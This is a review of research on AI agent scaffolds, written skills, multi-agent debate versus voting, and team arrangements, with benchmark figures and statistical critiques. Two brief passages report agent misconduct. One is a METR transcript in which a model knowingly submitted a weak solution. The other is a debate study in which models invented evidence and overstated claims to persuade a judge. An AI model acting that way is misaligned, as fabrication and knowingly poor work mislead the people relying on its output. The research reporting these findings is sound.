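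The choice of tools is one of three features of the experiment that complicate the comparison with the simple loop. The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. On the harder questions, the simple loop averaged 22 tool calls, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, and it also generated more text. Writing more therefore does not explain the structured scaffolds' better results, but a browser may need more steps than a search tool to find the same fact.

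Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, although the registered plan called for it to be on. A separate planner gives a model a chance to think before it acts. A model that already reasons at length might gain less from one, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on.

An unexpected error code from Anthropic's web-fetching tool ended 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs on the harder questions, and none of its simple-loop runs. Excluding those 43 runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. But they all required fetching pages, so their questions may have been harder. If so, the true gap lies between the two figures in the table.

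Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence about structure. With faulty runs excluded, Haiku scored 26 points higher on the harder questions when it had a rater and a revisable plan. Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference, and Gemini scored 11 points lower. An evaluator who chose a structure by testing one of these models could easily choose the wrong one for another.

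### METR's comparison with commercial scaffolds

METR got a different result in February 2026. It mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, a ReAct loop and *Triframe*, and tested whether the companies' own coding scaffolds would do better.

Triframe uses separate roles to choose each action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose next actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action, and then the cycle repeats. If the task is to fix a bug, one actor might propose editing the code immediately and another might propose reproducing the error first. A rejected proposal uses some tokens but doesn't change the files.

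METR compared these scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, which is also a loop but can start subagents to search code or plan. It tested GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex, a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and each company has optimised its scaffold for its own models.

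METR used the bootstrap to check whether the differences were real, repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the comparison. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly ahead. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was usually ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin. These results give no reason to prefer the commercial scaffolds, but they are too noisy to rule out a moderate difference.

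The token budget was one possible explanation. Each model had the same budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus's results in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The estimated time horizon barely changed.

METR's reading of the transcripts suggests that commercial scaffolds can be a poor fit for automated tests. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as weak, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve their results moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might be better suited to the Codex scaffold.

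### Why the two studies may differ

The studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Starace found no clear effect of scaffold choice for GPT-5.5, and METR found none for its predecessor, GPT-5. The large gaps in Starace's study are mostly among the Claude models, where the tool differences and faulty runs also matter most.

The baselines differed too. Starace's figure of 28 points is the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, and the worst was an unmodified default loop. METR compared scaffolds that its own staff or a model's developer had already worked on. Two well-developed scaffolds may score about the same even if a cruder one would score much lower.

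The tasks could also explain part of the difference. A GAIA question has one short answer, and an agent may have no sign that its answer is wrong, so a rater can add a useful check. METR's suite includes long software tasks, in which an agent can often run its code and find its own errors. METR also designed Triframe for reasoning models, whereas Starace's models had reasoning switched off.

METR's preliminary measurements suggest another explanation, which is that the best scaffold depends on the model. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 seemed to do better with Triframe. METR's main comparison therefore tested each commercial scaffold against whichever of METR's own two scaffolds was probably better for that model. If METR had used the worse one, the commercial scaffolds might have looked like an improvement.

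### Written skills in place of role agents

By 2026, some developers were replacing role agents with a single agent that loads written instructions, called *skills*, when it needs them. A skill is usually a folder containing a text file with a name, a short description and detailed steps. A reviewing skill for Gomoku might include steps to play a complete game, try to win along both diagonals, and attempt an illegal move.

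OpenHands (2026), an open-source platform for coding agents, loads skills in stages. At first the agent's context contains only each skill's name and description, and the scaffold adds the full instructions when a task matches. A single agent can therefore take on a reviewer's instructions without keeping them in its context the rest of the time. OpenHands recommends using skills for knowledge that only some tasks need, and keeping short rules that apply everywhere in a separate file. It also recommends testing a new skill several times by starting an agent and watching it work.

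A skill, which is a file of instructions for an agent, replaces the persona and can also describe the procedure, such as "write the tests before the code". A single agent that uses skills also avoids the losses that come with passing messages between agents. Adding a speciality means writing another file, whereas a role-based system needs another agent and a rule for when it should act.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, found in preliminary experiments that a single agent with skills could roughly match multi-agent systems on reasoning benchmarks with fewer tokens. But the agent's accuracy in choosing the right skill held steady only up to a certain size of skill library, then dropped sharply, especially when skills were similar. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, recommends grouping skills into a hierarchy so that the agent does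 not have to choose from one long list.

Anthropic's advice has moved in the same direction. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a scaffold encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself, and that these go out of date as models improve. For example, a separate planner may have helped an earlier model keep to a plan, but it may only add cost for a newer model that can do this by itself.

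*Agent Decomposition* (2026), a set of notes on an Anthropic workshop, describes the redesign of an inventory assistant that had a 400-line prompt, too many tools and several subagents hidden behind tools. The presenter moved the specialised instructions into skills, replaced many of the special-purpose tools with the ability to run code, and kept one separate agent for work that still needed isolation.

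Isolation is the main thing a skill cannot provide. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* lists three reasons to use subagents: isolating context, running tasks in parallel and applying specialised instructions. Skills can do only the last of these. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's exploring agent, for example, keeps what it reads out of the main conversation. A separate reviewer can also judge a program without having read the reasoning behind its author's mistake.

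Permissions are another reason to keep agents separate. Claude Code lets developers restrict each subagent's tools, so a reviewer could read files but not change them. In OpenHands, by contrast, an agent that loads a skill can still use only the tools, files and network access that its environment provides. Telling an agent in its written role not to edit a file does not remove its ability to do so.

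A single agent with skills is a better baseline for a role-based team than a single agent with a bare prompt. If the team beats an agent with no special instructions, the gain may come from the text of the role prompts. An evaluator can test this by giving one agent the same text as skills, along with the same tools and token budget. Any lead the team keeps is more likely to come from separate contexts or the procedure.

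## Debate

In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, whereas agents in a role-based team do different jobs. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a different procedure, also called debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human to help that person judge an answer.

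### From independent answers to a final vote

With K agents and T rounds, a debate runs as follows.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it without seeing any other answer. This is round 1.
2. The scaffold sends each agent the other agents' latest answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every agent has answered T times.
5. A program takes the most common final answer.

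In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225 gems and another gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's working, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. It reaches 595 a round later.

Du and colleagues mostly used three ChatGPT agents and two rounds of debate. Debate solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0%, a single agent 77.0% and a majority vote 81.0%. With only 100 problems per task, the 4-point lead over the vote on GSM8K is about the size of the sampling error in each score, and debate also used more model calls. Some debates reached the right answer although every agent had started with a wrong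 one, while others ended with all the agents confidently agreeing on a mistake.

### Variants

Debate designs differ in which positions the agents argue, who decides the answer, whose messages each agent reads, and which models take part. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) describes a design called Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" disputes it, and a judge picks the final answer and can end the debate early. In another design, ChatEval, agents can speak in turn or all at once, and a summariser can condense each round before the next begins.

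In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers, which saves tokens. In a centralised debate, a single agent reads all the answers and writes the updated answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested both layouts in the five-agent experiments described earlier. Averaged over two small models and seven benchmarks, sparse debate scored 0.716 after two rounds, all-to-all debate 0.715, and centralised debate 0.632.

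The agents in a debate can also run on different models. Du and colleagues gave 20 GSM8K problems to ChatGPT and Google's Bard. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two solved 17 when they debated.

Few studies compare these options systematically. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most designs use fixed links between all agents, pass messages on word for word and finish with a vote. It also found that researchers chose this pattern by convention.

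### When revision helps and when it hurts

Reading other answers can lead an agent to correct a mistake or to abandon a correct answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the point at which these effects balance. Let p be the average accuracy of the agents before a round. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during the round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. A share 1 − p of the agents are wrong and a share p are right, so the round changes average accuracy by

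(1 − p)a − pb.

Setting this to zero gives the threshold

p* = a/(a + b).

A round of debate raises accuracy, p, if p is below p* and lowers it if p is above. If each round corrects 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and turns 10% of correct answers wrong (b = 0.1), p* is 0.75. Agents that start at 0.60 gain 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and lose 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so they rise to 0.66. Agents that start at 0.80 gain 0.06 and lose 0.08, so they fall to 0.78. If a + b is at most 1, each round multiplies the distance to p* by 1 − a − b, here 0.6. Accuracy therefore settles towards 0.75 from either side, and extra rounds make less and less difference.

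The threshold describes individual agents, and the accuracy of the team's vote can change in the opposite direction. Suppose a round of debate raises five agents from 60% to 66% accuracy on yes-or-no questions but also makes them all agree. The vote's accuracy then falls from about 68% to 66%, because five agents that always agree are no more accurate together than one alone.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, put a number on this loss. If the correlation between any two agents' votes is ρ, then n agents carry the weight of only

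n/[1 + ρ(n − 1)]

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7, and no number of agents with that correlation can count as more than two.

The derivation of p* assumes that a and b stay constant however many peers are right. Real agents tend to follow the majority, so a is high when most peers are right and b is high when most are wrong. No single threshold then applies to a whole benchmark. In the extreme case, every agent adopts the majority answer after one round. On yes-or-no questions, five agents that are each 60% accurate then rise to 68%, and five that are each 40% accurate fall to 32%. A majority vote without debate gives the same scores.

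In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this kind of conformity in teams of ten copies of a small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) on hard mathematics and science questions. In the worst settings, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and a measure of how often peers' reasoning overturned a correct answer reached 70%. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two others. Control agents, which received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer, did at least as well as the debaters, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

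Conformity sometimes does more good than harm. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran debates with 23 open models and found that agents corrected more answers than they spoiled. Debate overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities in teams that mixed models, compared with 42.9% in teams of identical models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% in the second round and then stayed flat through the fifth.

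### Why debate alone may not raise expected correctness

Choi and colleagues argue that, without some bias towards the truth, debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In their model, an agent holds a positive weight for each possible answer. If the correct answer has weight α and all the weights add up to S, the agent answers correctly with probability p = α/S. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears among those it has read, including its own.

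Suppose the agent reads N answers, each correct with an average probability of p. It expects to add Np to the weight of the correct answer and always adds N to the total, so its expected new probability is

(α + Np)/(S + N) = (pS + pN)/(S + N) = p.

For example, let α = 6, S = 10 and N = 5, so that p is 0.6. If three of the five answers are correct, the new probability is 9/15, which is still 0.6. If all five are correct, it rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and if only one is correct, it falls to 7/15, or 0.47. The probability rises in some debates and falls in others, but its average across debates stays at 0.6, which makes the process a *martingale*. A vote can still help, because it amplifies any lead the correct answer already has.

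The argument relies on strong assumptions. Agents count answers and take nothing from the reasoning behind them, so a sound proof and a confident error have equal influence. The agents that one agent reads must also have the same average belief as that agent. This holds at the start for copies of one model that all read one another, but it can fail when a strong model debates with weak ones. (The paper extends the result to mixed teams by tracking a group-level quantity instead.)

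The threshold formula also gives this result. Suppose that in each round an agent copies a randomly chosen peer with probability s. A wrong agent then becomes right with probability a = sp, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b = s(1 − p). Substituting these into (1 − p)a − pb gives zero for every p.

Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. They then biased the process by having the scaffold lock in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, which raised accuracy on formal-logic questions from 0.500 to 0.683 after five rounds. This method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answers. In a usable version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round average for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.733 to 0.763, still slightly below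 the 0.769 of a plain vote.

Debate beats a vote when agents can recognise a correct answer that only a minority holds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain over a vote into three parts. Let v be the share of questions on which the first-round vote is right, h the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and u the share on which every agent is wrong. If debate solves a fraction R of the questions in h and a fraction I of those in u, but loses a fraction L of those in v, then

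gain = hR + uI − vL.

With v = 0.70, h = u = 0.15, R = 0.4, I = 0.1 and L = 0.05, the gain is 0.06 + 0.015 − 0.035 = 0.04, or 4 points. If the agents all make the same mistakes, h is small and debate can recover little, however well they judge one another's arguments.

Zhao and colleagues found that debate was no better than voting for the older model Qwen2.5-3B but brought a lasting improvement for Qwen3-4B. Debates among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% over eight test sets, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 samples. One set of 60 questions on morality, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%, accounted for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between them. Over the other seven sets, debate led by an average of about 0.8 points.

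### Comparisons with majority voting

Doubts about debate's advantage appeared soon after the method was introduced. In 2023, Smit and colleagues compared several debate systems with voting and other prompting methods, mostly using GPT-3.5. Debate did not reliably beat voting, but it was unusually sensitive to its settings. Telling agents to agree with one another 90% of the time moved Multi-Persona from the worst method to the best on a set of medical exam questions, so testing only the default prompt would have greatly underrated it. Stronger disagreement worked better on arithmetic puzzles designed to mislead intuition. The 90% setting also helped with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B.

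Later studies gave voting more computation relative to debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine samples, so both methods generated nine answers. The table shows average accuracy across the 23 models they tested.

| Task | Single agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
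| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference between debate and voting on CommonsenseQA was statistically significant. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting because debaters reread one another's answers. Given voting's lower token use, the PACE rule excludes a gain from debate on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, while the other two rows are undetermined.

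Giving the debaters personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered their accuracy. Three nearly identical personas lowered it most, by 4 to 7 points on the three harder tasks, while very different personas lowered it less. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows without any warning. Fixing this changed debate's average from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it.

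Even when the transcript fits, reading it can leave too little room to think. Nguyen and colleagues studied agents whose reading and reasoning share one fixed window. If the window holds W tokens, the question and overhead take c, and each peer's message takes m, then an agent in a group of n has

g = W − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. With W = 2,000, c = 200 and m = 300, an agent in a group of three has 1,200 tokens left, but an agent in a group of six has only 300. A model that needs 500 tokens to solve the problem would fail in the larger group. Voters read no messages, so each of them keeps 1,800.

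Across five open models and four tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons with the same context window and group size. Debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference was largest with small windows and almost disappeared with large ones, so the 93% figure is weaker evidence about current models with long context windows.

Two methods can also have similar average scores but succeed on different questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average because many wins and losses on individual questions cancelled out.

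### When messages can add information

Messages between agents can add information if the agents have different evidence, tools or knowledge from training, but not if the agents are identical and share a prompt.

Sometimes agents must pool all their evidence to do better than guess. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and must determine whether the sum of the bits is odd. One agent alone, or any two sharing their bits, can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty.

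A tool helps if it blocks bad revisions. Suppose a program that runs code rejects 90% of the changes that would turn a right answer into a wrong one and accepts every correction. In the earlier example, b falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and p* rises from 0.75 to about 0.97, so revision helps nearly every team. The single-agent baseline needs the same program for the comparison to be fair.

Different models may notice different mistakes. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of models on finding errors in text written by GPT-4. They scored the pairs by F2, which weights catching real errors more heavily than avoiding false alarms. When debaters had to argue opposite sides, they invented evidence and overstated their claims to win over the judge. A debate between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.9 out of 100,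 while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2. Debaters who aimed for consensus tended to drop disagreements that the judge needed to see.

Chen and colleagues then asked debaters to supply missing evidence, back their claims with quotations and concede correct points. The scaffold skipped the debate if the two models already agreed. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, this method raised the average F2 by 2.1 to 2.6 points over the better model alone, depending on which model also served as judge. It also beat voting that used a similar number of tokens. But when GPT-4o-mini had a much weaker partner, the pair scored 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini's solo score of 81.0 in the same repeated tests.

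Using a mixture of models does not by itself make debate better than voting. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 three-model teams with the standard procedure and found that debate scored 1.0 point below a vote over nine samples from the same models. The instructions to the debaters and the type of task may explain why Chen and colleagues got a different result.

### Experiments with shared and split evidence

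Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared shared with split evidence directly by running three-round debates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In a *placebo* debate, the scaffold replaced each peer's message with one of similar length about a different question. If real messages help because of their content, debates that use them should do better than the placebo.

On 250 MMLU-Pro questions, where every agent saw the same evidence, debate scored 0.567 and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 0.581 and used 13,982. The 95% interval for debate's score minus voting's runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one. The placebo debate scored 0.550, so there is little sign that the content of the messages mattered. Debate raised the share of questions on which the agents ended unanimous and wrong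 to 16.4%, from 2.4% for five independent answers.

The other test used 200 hidden-profile problems, in which each agent chose among four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other facts favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 0.925 | 777 |
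| Debate with placebo messages | 0.248 | 34,819 |
| Debate with split facts | 0.182 | 23,604 |
| Vote over five agents with split facts | 0.077 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers with split facts | 0.010 | 23,002 |

Debate scored 17 points higher than a vote over 30 answers, using almost the same number of tokens. This is not strong evidence that communication helped, because debate scored below both the placebo, in which agents received messages about other problems, and the 0.250 expected from random guessing. Voting scored poorly because most agents independently chose the wrong candidate, so adding votes made that choice more certain. Anything that made the agents change their answers could therefore raise their score towards chance. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4% of the time after real messages and 63% of the time after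 placebo ones.

The placebo was an imperfect control because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate. The same four candidate names also appeared in every problem, so messages from other problems could bias an agent towards a particular candidate. Even so, the result means that debate's lead over voting cannot be credited to shared evidence. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of problems.

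In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1 14B, debate solved none of 50 problems, although a single agent given all the facts solved all 50. The model put 94% of its text into private reasoning, which is not included in its messages to other agents. A scaffold that shared more of this reasoning might have done better. Stronger models may also be better at pooling evidence split among agents, as groups of Claude Mythos 5 were in Anthropic's hidden-profile test.

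## How far scores move from task to task

The arrangements described so far helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but most of the studies used different models, prompts and tools, so their results are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues ran the same five arrangements, a single agent and four kinds of team, on six benchmarks. They tested each arrangement with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

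### Scores on six benchmarks

The table gives average scores across models, with the relative change from a single agent in brackets. Scores with only two decimals were calculated from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Manager with workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | 0.55 (+57%) | 0.631 (+81%) | 0.609 (+75%) |
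| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 0.568 | 0.170 (−70%) | 0.282 (−50%) | 0.332 (−42%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | 0.56 (−11%) | 0.621 (−1%) | 0.664 (+6%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | 0.21 (−35%) | 0.319 (0%) | 0.347 (+9%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.522 | 0.444 (−15%) | 0.506 (−3%) | 0.494 (−5%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | 0.350 (+2%) | 0.278 (−19%) | 0.322 (−6%) |

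The fourth kind of team, a hybrid in which a manager's workers could also message one another, did not have the highest average on any benchmark.

Relative changes can make effects of similar size look different. A manager raised the finance score by 28.2 points and lowered the PlanCraft score by 28.6 points, but the relative changes were 81% and 50% because the finance baseline was lower. The largest absolute change was a 39.8-point loss for independent agents on PlanCraft.

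### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The transcripts suggest an explanation. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. When a manager split the same job among three workers, one researched the recipe, one checked the inventory and one did the crafting. The first two workers added nothing, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. Longer crafting tasks are also hard to divide because each step changes which materials are available for the next.

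A Finance Agent question about a merger has parts that agents can research separately, without waiting for each other's results. A single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another. In the team, one worker covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The manager then combined their findings.

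Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and suggested that teams stop helping above about 0.40. But teams had opposite effects on Finance Agent and PlanCraft, which had almost the same complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419). The score also partly reflects how much teams lost on each benchmark, so it cannot independently predict those losses. Whether the work divides into independent parts explains the contrast better.

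Software is a less clear case, because some parts of a program depend on others. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. Kim and colleagues' teams lost much less on SWE-bench Verified, where having a manager lowered the score by 1.6 points on average.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools, citing a negative coefficient for efficiency multiplied by tool count in their statistical model. That coefficient implies the opposite, because single agents have the highest efficiency in their data and the term therefore lowers their predicted score, relative to teams, as tools increase. The average scores don't support the conclusion either, since debate raised the average on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and a manager lowered the average on Terminal-Bench,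 which has two.

### The cost of using one arrangement everywhere

Suppose an evaluator must choose an arrangement for the four benchmarks on which Kim and colleagues used 50 to 100 tasks.

| Benchmark | Always one agent | Always a manager | Best arrangement for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.631 (manager) |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.568 (one agent) |
| Workbench | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 (debate) |
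| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.347 (debate) |
| Average | 0.466 | 0.463 | 0.553 |

Always using one agent averages 46.6%, and always using a manager averages 46.3%. These averages are close because the manager's gain on finance offsets its loss on crafting. Choosing the best arrangement for each benchmark averages 55.3%, about nine points higher than either fixed choice. Always using debate averages 48.8%, which is 6.5 points below choosing the best arrangement each time.

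The 55.3% is slightly inflated because it averages the same results used to pick the winners. The leads on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus are only about three points and could be partly luck. But an evaluator who used a manager for finance and one agent for everything else would average 53.7%, so most of the gain comes from that one well-supported decision. When the other two benchmarks are added, the loss from using the same organisation for every task falls to about six points for one agent and seven for a manager.

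### What the study held equal

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same task prompts and tools, but the iteration limits in their appendix differ. A single agent can use 10 iterations, three debaters can use 27 over three rounds of three iterations each, and a manager's three workers can use 45 over five rounds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi nevertheless classifies these limits as approximately matched.

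The number of turns actually used also varied, averaging 7.2 for single agents, 26.1 for debates and 27.7 for manager-worker teams. The paper reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all the arrangements, but Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no description of a per-task token limit enforced by the scaffold.

Under the PACE rule, this makes the losses more convincing than the gains. On PlanCraft, teams did worse despite taking more turns. On Finance Agent, the manager's advantage may come partly from the extra work. Single agents usually stopped before reaching their limit of 10, so raising the limit alone might not have helped them, but telling them to keep searching might have.

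The "decentralised" teams held debates, so their results are weak evidence of how peers would perform if they divided up work in a shared codebase. The independent agents' average of 37.0% can't be used to predict how well a majority vote would do, because their aggregator only joined the outputs.

### The 45% ceiling

The best-known claim in the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. It comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 scores. Let P be the single-agent score and N the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The relevant part of the equation is

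predicted score = … + 0.040N + 0.250P − 0.236PN + …

Raising N by one standard deviation changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single-agent baseline, measured in standard deviations from the average. The change is zero at P ≈ 0.17, a single-agent score of about 45%. It is a loss of about 20 points when the baseline is one standard deviation above average, and a gain of about 28 points when the baseline is one standard deviation below.

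The ceiling's location is uncertain. The 95% interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 were exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it. The calculation also varies only the number of agents, but replacing a single agent with a team changes other terms in the equation too, such as efficiency and redundancy.

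The evidence for a ceiling is weaker than it first appears, because the 260 scores come from only six benchmarks and scores on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the PN term, on which the ceiling depends, rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They describe capability saturation as their most robust finding because the term for P alone remained significant. But that term is positive, and means only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent already does well.

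Kim and colleagues also tested the rule on 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, and it predicted the right direction in 15. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose from 65% to 70%. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, and the margin of error is typically about 20 points either way. In five of the 15 correct predictions, the best team's result differed from the single agent's by one task.

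The check also compares the single agent with the best of four teams, which favours the teams. If all five arrangements were equally good, a team would have the top score about 80% of the time, ignoring ties. There would then be about a 13% chance of a team winning all nine cases below 45%, as happened here. A manager-worker team alone won only five of those nine. The results above 45% are more convincing, because the single agent beat even the best of four teams in six of seven cases.

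Another bias arises from comparing a gain with its own baseline. If a single agent has a lucky run, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down. Yang and Shi show that the fitted slope between baseline and gain tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences in ability. If λ is 0.8 and the true slope is zero, the fitted slope is −0.2. Each extra 10 points of baseline would then appear to reduce the gain by 2 points, even with no real relationship.

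Yang and Shi avoided this bias by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain. They tested six models on customer-service conversations about airlines, shopping and telecoms. In the team, a manager spoke to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. Thirteen pairings of a model with a subject passed their main technical checks. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of these and about the same in one. The 45% rule wrongly predicted a gain in two of the 12, where the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. The rule was right about the other ten, but a rule that always chose the single agent would have been right about all 12.

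This experiment is a poor test of how well a good team could do. The manager planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only 25% of the manager's orders to change records. Yang and Shi built a fix that raised this to 72% in a small trial, but did not repeat the main experiment with it. Many teams also ran out of tokens. On telecom tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.3% alone and 10.7% as a team, and 68% of the team's conversations used up the token budget.

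Later results do not support a fixed ceiling of 45%. In Vals AI's experiment, a team of GPT 6 Sol agents scored 7.3 points above a baseline of 77.6%. On BrowseComp, Anthropic's ten-agent team scored 3.1 points above a baseline of about 90.5%. Each team eliminated about a third of the baseline's failures. The study's own averages also include exceptions, such as debate's gain on Workbench from a baseline of 62.9%.

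Vals AI's team cost more than its single agent, so its gain doesn't rule out a ceiling when both use the same amount of computation. But a single-agent score above 45% doesn't give evaluators looking for the highest score a good reason to stop testing teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

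### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debates, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for teams with a manager. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, so they do not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

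A simpler measure divides the team's error rate by the single agent's:

task-level amplification = (1 − team score)/(1 − single-agent score).

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent agents, the average scores give (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.18, or 18% more failures than single agents. A ratio of 17 would be impossible here, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

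The transcript measure also does little to explain the scores. In the regression, neither the measure (p = 0.658) nor its product with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was significant. The measure's product with the single-agent baseline was significant after allowing for shared benchmarks (p = 0.030), but not after correcting for the 19 coefficients that Kim and colleagues tested.

A manager may still catch some kinds of error. Single agents failed to use earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the setting, while teams with a manager failed to in 8.3%. Hybrid teams had the most trouble coordinating, with misread messages or conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a manager.

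### Predicting the best arrangement

Evaluators would not need to test every arrangement if an equation could identify the best one in advance. The full equation of Kim and colleagues explains about 37% of the variation in scores held out from fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, with only a general measure of model ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the other 16 parameters add very little. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement one value for efficiency, one for overhead and one for redundancy, and used them on every benchmark. These values therefore cannot capture how a team behaved on a particular task. Replacing the general measure of ability with each model's average score as a single agent raised R² to 0.413.

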